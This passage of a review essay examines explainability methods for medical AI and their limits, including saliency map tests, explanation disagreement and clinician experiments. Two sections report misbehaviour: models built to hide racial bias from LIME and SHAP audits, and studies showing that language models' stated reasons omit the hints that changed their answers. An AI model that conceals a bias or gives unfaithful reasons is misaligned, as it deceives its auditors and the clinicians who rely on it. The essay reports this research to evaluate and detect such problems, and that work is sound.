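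The effect of a pair of inputs is harder to read than a single curve because it is a surface, like a contour map. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs, so developers usually keep only a few. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says these surfaces are often too irregular to check against medical knowledge, and restricts each one to a single smooth hill or hollow. On six datasets, the restricted models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs and came close to those with unrestricted pairs.

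### Where additive models keep up with deep networks

The accuracy a hospital loses by choosing an additive model over a neural network depends on its data. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that compared the two on 430 tabular datasets and found that neither consistently performed better. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets, but this advantage shrank over the years. The review counted a network as "large" if it had about 150 weights or more, so it provides little evidence about deep learning. Its search also ended in November 2024, before the newest networks appeared.

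Those newest networks are tabular foundation models, which developers train on many tables so that they can predict from a new one straight away. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a ranking of 99 methods on the 51 datasets of the TabArena benchmark, using Elo ratings, as in chess. A method rated 400 points above another should do better on about 10 datasets out of 11. The last column of the table shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method on each dataset was than that of the listed method.

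| Method | Type | Elo rating | Error reduction with the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Tabular foundation model | 1,859 | 8% |
| RealMLP | Neural network trained on each dataset | 1,476 | 15% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17% |
| NN-Torch | Simpler neural network | 1,271 | 19% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Readable additive model | 1,254 | 21% |
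| Linear model | Readable | 988 | 34% |

The explainable boosting machine almost matches the simpler neural network, but the leading foundation model should beat it on about 98 per cent of datasets. The gap has grown quickly. In the original *TabArena* (2025) ranking, RealMLP scored 1,569 and the explainable boosting machine 1,292. It was easier to defend Rudin's view that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth for structured data before such foundation models existed. But the datasets come from many fields, so the ranking does not show how much accuracy a hospital would lose on its own records.

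Additive models may also lose less accuracy on patients unlike those in their training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) left a region of the data out of training in each of 40 datasets, then tested models on that region. Their additive model's accuracy fell less than LightGBM's. This only partly supports the case for readable models, because their model fits surfaces for every pair of inputs at several levels of detail, and a long patient record would produce too many for anyone to look through.

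Additive models don't help with raw images, because they would need a separate curve for every pixel value. The images first have to be converted into features that a radiologist would recognise.

### Networks that name findings first

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. A deep network g turns the image x into a list of named findings, and a second, usually simpler, model f turns the findings into a diagnosis:

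ŷ = f(g(x))

In a concept bottleneck model, one model identifies named findings in an image and a second makes the prediction from those findings alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), one such network graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Its typical error was 0.418 of a grade, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On photographs of birds, the best version misidentified 20 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

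A radiologist can correct a finding and let the second model recalculate the diagnosis. Suppose it computes the arthritis grade as

grade = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs + 0.2 × calcification

and the network scores these findings 1, 3 and 1. The grade is 0.6 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 2.0, which on the usual scale of 0 to 4 means definite arthritis. The radiologist sees that the "bone spur" is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0. The grade drops to 0.8, which rounds to 1, or doubtful arthritis.

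Correcting one of the network's mistakes can also make the diagnosis worse. Suppose the network had also scored the narrowing too low, and it should have been 3. The true grade is then 1.8 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.0, so the network's two mistakes had cancelled out. The radiologist moves the grade away from the right answer by correcting only the bone spur.

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, studied this problem in breast ultrasound. They compared two ways of training networks to accept corrections, one of which focuses on the worst case. The worst-case method reduced the harm from corrections, but it reduced their benefit even more in all 21 comparisons. A model can appear safe to correct only because it barely responds to corrections. A buyer would therefore need to know how often corrections help as well as how often they harm.

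In an earlier breast ultrasound study, correcting a network's findings made its cancer predictions better or worse depending on how far each correction moved the network's score. Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, trained the network to predict five standard properties of a lesion, such as its shape and margin, and then whether it was cancer. They simulated a radiologist who corrected every wrong finding. Moving the score just past the halfway mark, to 0.51, raised the AUC from 0.863 to 0.885, but moving it to 0.99 lowered the AUC to 0.839. A radiologist who clicks "irregular margin" would not know that this setting matters. The researchers suggest that the AUC fell with the larger change because the second model, which predicts cancer from the findings, had been trained on less extreme scores.

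Training the network requires labelled findings as well as diagnoses. One radiologist labelled 10,291 images for this study, which would take about 170 hours at a minute per image. A second radiologist read 900 of them. The two agreed well about the margin (0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly about the appearance of the tissue behind the lesion (0.31), which was also the property the network predicted worst (AUC 0.62). More labelling by the same person would not solve this, because specialists disagree about the right label.

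Concept bottlenecks are still unproven in clinics. *Latest Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* describes one that detects appendicitis in children from ultrasound. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* considers interpretable ultrasound models for this disease promising, but finds a wide gap between their reported performance and their readiness for clinical use. It calls for prospective studies and tests at other hospitals, which any black-box model would also need.

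### Information hidden in the findings

A list of findings can look like a complete explanation of a diagnosis but omit information that decided it. The network gives each finding a score, such as 0.90 for "irregular cells", which a doctor reads as a 90 per cent probability that the finding is present. But training may have led the network to encode other information in the exact value, a problem known as leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives the example of a cancer model whose findings cover only a local biopsy. If other data indicate that the cancer has spread, the network may encode this in the biopsy scores, for example by giving "irregular cells" 0.97 instead of 0.90. The doctor would read both scores as "present", but the second model, which makes the diagnosis from the scores, would treat them as different diseases.

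Developers can reduce leakage by rounding each score to yes or no before it reaches the second model. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) says that *hard* concept bottlenecks do this, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage remains. Developers can also train the second model on the experts' labels instead of the network's scores, so that it never learns to use extra information encoded in those scores. In the knee study, this increased the error from 0.418 to 0.435.

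*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of findings is incomplete, as most lists probably are. Corrections can still work as long as they don't overwrite the extra information. This is a good argument about accuracy, but a doctor can't use the extra information to explain a diagnosis to a patient, because it has no name. Bunnell and colleagues tested an explicit version of this compromise by adding one unnamed number to the five findings. This raised the AUC to 0.875 without corrections, but mild corrections no longer improved it, apparently because the second model had come to rely on the unnamed number.

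### Features found inside trained networks

Sparse autoencoders avoid the cost of labelling by looking for readable features in a network that has already been trained. A network represents an image internally as a list of numbers, each of which usually mixes several ideas. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild this list from a large set of features, using only a few at a time:

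h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here h is the internal list, each d is a feature's fixed pattern, and each a is that feature's strength in this image. Most features have a strength of zero. Because so few are active at once, each is more likely to stand for one recognisable thing. A person must then name each feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied the method to two image networks and 909,873 CT and MRI images. They found features for body regions, types of scan and viewing angles. A language model that can read images named 100 features from each network, but no doctor checked the names. When a separate run of the same model had to choose each feature's name from five options, it chose correctly for 83 features from one network and 70 from the other,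 compared with about 20 expected from guessing.

In one of the networks, the ten most useful features kept 88 per cent of the original AUC of 0.907 for recognising anatomy, leaving an AUC of about 0.80. Since guessing scores 0.5, this is a loss of more than a quarter of the network's advantage over guessing. The scans showed only normal anatomy, so the study does not establish whether the method finds features for disease.

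*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) examined a network trained on chest X-rays and their reports, and found that the autoencoder's features were easier to interpret than the network's own numbers. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses an autoencoder on MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, to study why its answers sometimes change when a question is reworded, which could help a developer find a fault. All three are laboratory studies, not reports of clinical use. Wesp and colleagues list expert evaluation as a next step, so even the names of the features still need checking before a clinician could rely on them.

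### Similar past cases

Wesp and colleagues also used their features to search for similar images. Searching with only a scan's five strongest features found matches almost as close as searching with the full internal list. A hospital could use such a search to support a diagnosis, for example by showing a radiologist the five past lung nodules most like the one on her screen, with their biopsy results.

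A doctor who is shown similar past cases can look at the old scans, read the records and decide whether the resemblance is medically relevant, but she can't see why the software considered the cases similar or whether the diagnostic network relied on anything like them. The matches can also mislead her. If the archive contains only nodules that somebody thought worth a biopsy, cancer will be more common among the matches than among her own patients.

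Röber and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ten clinicians found similar cases less helpful than other explanations. Patients with similar records may have very different outcomes, and the cases the software selects depend on how it defines similarity.

### Written reasons and linked sources

A language model can write out reasons for a diagnosis. A doctor can check them against the patient's record and her own knowledge of the disease, and reject the diagnosis if a fact is wrong or the argument is poor. But a good argument doesn't show that the model reached its answer that way.

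Developers can narrow this gap by controlling what the language model receives. In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, one model predicts named findings from a photograph of a skin lesion, and a language model uses them to make the diagnosis. A doctor could check the findings against the patient's skin, but could not check how the language model weighed them. When the researchers replaced all the predicted findings with the correct ones, accuracy rose on every dataset. They simulated these corrections, however, and real doctors would miss some errors and might introduce others.

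Another technique is to split an answer into separate claims and link each to a source. Suppose a system advises a doctor to stop a patient's metformin, a diabetes drug, before a scan with contrast dye. The first claim, that the patient takes metformin, links to her medication list. The second, that her kidney function is 28, links to a laboratory report. The third, that doctors should withhold the drug when kidney function is below 30, links to a guideline. The doctor can open all three sources in under a minute without knowing anything about the model.

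The doctor can't tell from the links what the system left out. If a newer laboratory report shows the patient's kidney function is 55, the advice could be wrong even if all three claims match their sources. The doctor also has to judge whether the claims support the conclusion. Linked sources could still help a maker qualify for the FDA's exemption by showing the basis of a recommendation, provided the doctor has time to read them.

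### Uncertainty and referral

Instead of giving reasons, a system can state how likely it is to be right and pass doubtful cases to a person. This works only if its probabilities are calibrated, which means that

P(disease | predicted probability = p) = p

About 20 per cent of patients given a 20 per cent risk should have the disease. A hospital can check this by comparing past predictions with outcomes.

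Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans and gets 60 wrong. The hospital sends a radiologist the 200 scans the network is least certain about, which include 45 of the errors. The network decides the other 800 and gets 15 wrong, so its error rate falls from 6 per cent to about 2. The hospital can do this without knowing how the network reads a scan, but it doesn't know which 15 results are wrong.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 10 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that predicts a 10 per cent risk for everyone is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't. A model can also be calibrated overall while overstating the risk for one group and understating it for another, so the hospital has to check calibration separately for each group.

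It also has to repeat the check when its equipment changes. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists poor calibration among the barriers to clinical use. It describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI scans from 13 European centres, in which the AUC fell by 0.05 on average when researchers tested models on scans from a different manufacturer or protocol. The study measured accuracy rather than calibration, but a network may be just as confident when it is wrong about a kind of scan it wasn't trained on.

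In the study of ten clinicians that Röber and colleagues cite, participants wanted a certainty score with each prediction because overall accuracy wasn't enough for them.

### Model cards

A model card, like those required under HTI-1, describes the model as a whole. Röber and colleagues report that pathologists in an earlier study wanted to know what data a tool had been trained on and how readily it labels something as cancer. Practitioners in another study asked how recent the model was.

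A doctor can use a model card to decide whether a model suits her patient. If the card lists no children in the training data, she has a good reason to ignore the model's prediction for a six-year-old, whatever a heat map shows. For an adult like those in the training data, the card gives her an average error rate, but she can't tell from it whether this particular prediction is wrong.

The card also depends on what the developer chooses to record. Doohan and colleagues found that many published papers left out the size of the network, and some even left out the number of cases.

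## Technical tests of explanation tools

Nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, so researchers test explanation tools indirectly. They change the model or its input in a known way and check whether the explanation changes as it should. Such tests are rare in medical research. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that 193 of the 371 cancer-imaging studies they reviewed validated the explanations. Of those 193, 104 relied on the judgement of experts or users and 10 on quantitative measures. Most of the rest mixed several approaches.

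*PulmoX-Net* presents a network for classifying chest X-rays and includes a typical expert review. Clinicians looked at 100 Grad-CAM heat maps and gave them an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. They thought 93 focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, and noticed that nine highlighted visible artefacts. But all 100 maps came from images the network had classified correctly. Also, a map that highlighted the lungs regardless of which parts of the image the network had used would have scored well.

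### Scrambling the network

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't have depended on it.

Maps made from plain gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each pixel, changed as they should when random weights replaced the trained ones, and so did Grad-CAM maps. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, produced much the same map with either set of weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, failed in the same way.

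Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had scrambled much of the network, but the signs of the scores had changed. A pixel that had counted towards "bird" might now count against it. Many heat maps show only the size of each score, so a viewer could easily miss the change.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, but Guided Backpropagation still produced a plausible-looking map that highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a network. On a chest X-ray, such a map would probably trace the ribs and the heart, and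 might look sensible for many diagnoses.

A method that fails this test is no use for finding faults in a network, but one that passes may still be unfaithful. For example, a program that used the weights to choose pixels at random would pass.

The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that the output of methods that leave the slopes unmodified changes when the weights are randomized.

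Developers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between a new image network's maps before and after randomising its weights. It concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which is more than the test can establish.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

Another approach is to check whether a heat map highlights the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test X-rays, and the researchers treated these outlines as correct. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well people do the task.

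The researchers measured overlap by dividing the area inside both outlines by the area inside at least one of them. If two outlines each cover 100 squares and share 50, the overlap is 50 / 150, or 0.33. They also calculated a hit rate, which is how often the hottest point of the map fell inside the correct outline.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but in the July 2022 version of the paper its overlap was on average 27 per cent worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29 per cent worse. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76 per cent worse. This is consistent with Grad-CAM's coarse grid, since lesions can be small. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56 per cent better than the radiologists'.

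An accurate network can still produce poor saliency maps. The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.97, but the map's hottest point was on the device only 36 per cent of the time. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the network was more confident, so its maps were least accurate when the network was unsure, which is when a doctor might most want one.

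This test measures how well a map locates disease, which is different from faithfulness. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors inserted to treat it, a faithful map will highlight the drain and score badly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether the network or the saliency method caused a poor result.

*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used eye-tracking instead of outlines. In one comparison, radiologists' gaze patterns had a similarity of 0.63 to each other, while the best version of Grad-CAM scored 0.44. The same objection applies, because a network can be accurate without using the areas radiologists look at.

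### When tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation tools contradict each other. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the scores were not comparable because each method uses its own scale, so they compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

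The researchers turned these habits into measures. Suppose LIME lists a patient's age, glucose and smoking as the main reasons for a prediction, in that order, and SHAP lists glucose, age and weight. The lists share two of three inputs, so their feature agreement is 0.67. No input has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 0.

The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on less than 10 per cent of the top 11 words and their ranks. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches of the image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation was 0.001 between the single-pixel rankings from integrated gradients and those from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. Agreement may therefore depend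 heavily on how finely the user divides the image.

Agreement looked better on the COMPAS data, partly because the researchers compared the top five of only seven inputs. Any two such lists must share at least three inputs.

In a separate study, 25 academics and industry practitioners looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on if they disagreed. The participants chose SHAP 67 per cent of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which is risky if the model has learned something implausible.

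Fourteen participants had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven resolved the conflicts with personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The paper's headline finding, that 86 per cent of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, comes from these 14 people. The intensive-care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed could accept conflicting explanations because they would examine the patient anyway, but a developer deciding whether to release a model can't do that.

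Two explanation tools can disagree about a prediction without either being unfaithful, because they define an input's contribution differently. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This would spare users some confusion, but it wouldn't prove the explanations faithful, since methods can agree and still be wrong.

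*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are correlated, and includes a computer-checked proof. The basic argument assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different inputs. Suppose two blood tests carry almost the same information, and a hospital trains its network twice. The first version relies more on test A and the second on test B. A faithful ranking has to change between versions, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same either puts A and B in the wrong order for one version, so it isn't faithful, or leaves their order open, so it isn't complete.

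This means that when a hospital routinely retrains its model, the main reason given for a patient's risk could change even if the risk doesn't. It also gives social scientists another reason not to treat one model's ranking as a finding about the world, which Del Giudice warned against in the case of brain regions.

### Predicting what happens when an input changes

People often use a feature's score to judge whether changing the feature would change the prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such judgments can be no better than guesses. It cites as an example a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on the overall survival result.

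For example, three models predict the risk of a complication from the daily dose of a drug. A patient takes 50 mg, and the explanation tool compares her with someone who takes none.

| Model | Risk at 0 mg | Risk at 40 mg | Risk at 50 mg (the patient) | Risk at 60 mg | Score for dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rises steadily | 10% | 26% | 30% | 34% | +20 |
| B, rises to 40 mg, then falls | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | +20 |
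| C, rises to 40 mg, then stays flat | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | +20 |

SHAP and integrated gradients both give the dose a score of +20 percentage points in all three models, because the scores must add up to the difference between 30 and 10 per cent and dose is the only input. Cutting the dose to 40 mg would lower the predicted risk in model A, raise it in model B and leave it unchanged in model C. A doctor who took the score to mean that this cut would reduce the predicted risk would therefore be wrong about models B and C.

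The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under these conditions:

1. The method is complete, so its scores have to add up as they do in the example. It is also linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up a separate curve for each input, each input's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
2. The input can vary around the patient's value, and the comparison data include values outside the range of interest. In the example, the range is 40 to 60 mg and the comparison value is 0.
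3. The model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any of the ways in question near the patient and to bend as needed elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but linear models do not.
4. The user has only the scores to go on.

Suppose the user wants to detect models in which the risk falls as the dose rises. Sensitivity is the share of such models that she detects, and specificity is the share of other models that she correctly leaves alone, both in the worst case. The theorem states that

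specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If someone using the scores detects 80 per cent of the falling models, she can be sure of correctly identifying at most 20 per cent of the others as not falling. She could do as well by ignoring the scores and randomly answering "falling" 80 per cent of the time.

This is a worst-case result, and it may not hold for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The networks were small, however, and the images showed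 digits, clothes and everyday objects, so the results may not apply exactly to medical scans.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with the input changed. In the example, the software could calculate the risk at 40 mg. Harder questions need more runs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a network's output, detecting an effect more than 90 per cent of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply. At 1,000 predictions a second, that would take 20 seconds. The answer still describes only the model, not what a lower dose would do to the patient.

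### Hiding a bias

A company may be able to hide a model's bias from LIME and SHAP. Both tools alter a person's record and measure how the model's output changes, but the altered records often look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this to build models that discriminated by race or gender on real records but looked harmless when examined with the tools. For most test records, the explanations named an irrelevant variable as the main reason. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, and the models designed to fool it didn't always reproduce the original bias.

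The experiment involved deliberate deception, so it doesn't show how often explanations miss a bias that nobody has tried to hide. It also didn't test gradient-based methods. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

An auditor could have found these biases without an explanation tool. One model rated defendants as high-risk if they were African American and as low-risk otherwise, so counting its predictions by race would have exposed the bias. Subtler biases would be harder to find this way, but a company can't disguise the count if the auditor chooses the records and uses those of real people.

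### Planting a false cue

If researchers plant a misleading cue in the training data, they know what an explanation should reveal. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age. They counted the network as defective if adding the tag to other X-rays made it classify more than 85 per cent of them as pre-puberty. They also trained normal networks that ignored the tag, and repeated the experiment with stripes, blurred backgrounds, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

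When the defective bone-age network received a tagged X-ray, its saliency maps highlighted the tag. Across four methods, their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the normal network's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same comparison, although that network didn't rely on the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore have rejected a sound network.

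A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reliably reveal the defect in that case. Their numbers are less clear-cut, because for three of the four methods, the defective and normal networks produced only weakly similar maps of untagged hand X-rays (0.35 to 0.39). But a developer rarely has a normal copy of the network for comparison, and a difference between two maps wouldn't point to a tag that is in neither image. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

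*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure, and its more optimistic results suggest that some explanations may help to detect unknown cues. The most reliable test of a suspected cue is to add it to other images and see whether the output changes, which is also how a defective network was defined. This test requires no explanation tool, but someone has to suspect the cue first.

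Explanations may be even less useful for records that change over time, such as readings from an intensive-care monitor. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested saliency methods on artificial data in which they knew which inputs carried information and when. Many methods did little better than a random ranking, even for networks that were more than 95 per cent accurate. They often identified the right moment but highlighted nearly every input at that moment. In a hospital, such a saliency map might show that something at 3 a.m. mattered, but not whether it was heart rate or blood pressure. The researchers improved the maps substantially by scoring each moment first, then scoring inputs only within the important moments.

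### The COVID-19 X-ray networks

The best-known success for saliency maps in medicine came during the pandemic, when many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that such networks did very well on X-rays from the sources they were trained on but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The training images with and without COVID-19 had come from different sources, so a network could score well by recognising the source.

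Saliency maps helped show how the networks did this. They often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then altered images to check that features like these affected the predictions.

Testing at other hospitals revealed a problem, the maps suggested its cause, and the altered images confirmed it. The maps alone would have been weaker evidence, since Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues saw maps highlight a tag that the network ignored. But without the maps, the researchers might not have known which marks to alter. LIME was similarly useful in revealing that a text classifier relied on words in message headers.

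### Testing a language model's written reasons

Researchers also use planted cues to test the reasons language models give for their answers. They add a hint to a question, check whether it changes the answer, and then check whether the model's reasons mention it. For example, a tester could add "a colleague thinks this is pneumonia" to a case description. If the diagnosis changes to pneumonia but the model cites only the patient's cough and fever, its explanation omits what changed the answer.

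Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell. Accuracy fell most, by 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks, when the user suggested a wrong answer in the question. The models' written explanations supported the wrong answers but almost never mentioned the pattern in the examples or the user's suggestion.

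Newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer did better, but still performed poorly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had changed its answer 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Later models have replaced both, so these rates may no longer apply. The questions also weren't clinical cases, and a model that doesn't mention a hint may still report accurately which symptoms it considered. A hospital that wants to rely on written reasons could run the same test on its own model with clinical hints, such as a referring doctor's opinion or the patient's insurance status.

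### Debugging, audit and single cases

Explanation tools are best supported as debugging aids. A developer can follow up a suspicious heat map by altering the image, and a false lead wastes only some time. The tools are less useful for showing that a model has no faults, because a heat map that looks normal may not show a cue that nobody thought of.

Auditors can also use explanations to decide what to investigate, but they need evidence that the company can't shape. They can get it by comparing error rates between groups and rerunning the model on real records with one detail changed. The CFPB has told American lenders to validate their post-hoc explanations. A lender can directly check the claim that an applicant would have got the loan with £5,000 less debt. The claim that debt contributed 12 points to the refusal is much harder to validate, because the number depends on the method and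 the comparison group.

The tests give least support to using a heat map to justify a single diagnosis. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports the chest X-ray benchmark's conclusion that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. Most of these experiments used older networks than those now on sale. A maker could show that its own maps do better, but it would have to test them on its own network, including on cases the network gets wrong.

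## Controlled experiments with clinicians and lay users

People usually make better decisions when they can see an accurate model's prediction. Adding an explanation often helps little more, and it can make people more likely to follow the model when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments, with participants ranging from specialists to people with no medical training.

In a typical experiment, participants judge a case, see a model's advice and decide whether to change their answer. The strongest designs randomly assign people to see the advice with or without an explanation, so any difference between the groups is probably due to the explanation. Most of the cases are vignettes, which are short prepared descriptions or images that don't involve a patient awaiting care, so accepting advice on them doesn't show that someone would use the model routinely.

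### Acceptance and trust

Clinicians accept advice more often if it comes with reasons in medical terms. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision on each vignette, saw the software's result and decided again. The result came on its own, with SHAP scores or with a clinical explanation, and acceptance was highest with the clinical explanation. The Emory clinicians likewise preferred alerts that gave medical reasons. Such reasons need not reflect how the model reached its result.

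In a randomised trial with 356 clinicians, linking a language model's claims to their sources greatly increased trust. Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, split the model's cancer treatment recommendations into separate claims and linked each to a guideline. The share of clinicians' ratings that expressed trust rose from 26.9 to 66.5 per cent. The links raised trust by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional forms of transparency. However, trust ratings don't show whether the clinicians would have chosen better treatments.

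Seeing how a model's predictions turn out may increase reliance more than an explanation does. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, tested this in two online experiments with 800 and 711 members of the public. Participants predicted whether speed-dating couples would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing the AI's. Some also saw a SHAP chart of the factors that mattered most to the model overall, or a LIME chart of those that mattered most for the particular couple. Half the groups learned the actual outcome after each answer.

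Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final prediction − initial prediction) / (AI's prediction − initial prediction)

If someone first estimates 40 per cent, receives an AI estimate of 80 and settles on 60, the weight is 20 / 40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by only about 0.1 to 0.15, and three of the four estimates for them could have been due to chance. The effects on accuracy were smaller. The AI's predictions alone reduced participants' average error by 14.6 per cent. The reduction was 17.0 per cent with a SHAP chart, 15.8 per cent with a LIME chart, and 18.5 per cent with outcomes but no chart. Neither chart had a statistically clear effect on accuracy,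 and learning the outcomes had a clear effect only in the first experiment.

Participants who had just lost accuracy by following the AI also relied on it less for the next couple, but only if they had seen the outcome. Doctors rarely get such quick feedback. A biopsy result may take weeks, and if a doctor treats a patient because of a high predicted risk, she won't find out what would have happened without the treatment. A hospital could instead show its staff how the model's earlier predictions for local patients turned out, which it can do for any deep network.

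Explanations can also raise confidence without raising trust. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested nine sonographers and one trainee doctor on estimating gestational age from ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with its explanations as well. The model explained an estimate by showing matching parts of its training images, like the bird networks that Rudin describes.

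Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's predictions, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations, though the second drop could easily have been due to chance. The model alone was off by 9.4 days. Participants became slightly more confident when they saw explanations, but they did not agree with the model significantly more often. Their agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, which could also have been due to chance.

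Individual results varied widely around these averages. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent of images, while another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Some participants made larger errors with explanations than without. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would find them helpful. A hospital therefore couldn't easily choose in advance which staff should see explanations.

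By the end of the study, the participants were also less comfortable with using such models in their own practice, with their average score on this question falling from 4.3 to 3.5. Some had found the explanations confusing or noticed that the model didn't judge images the way they did. The study was small, and everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Still, the explanation tool may have made these clinicians less willing to adopt a model.

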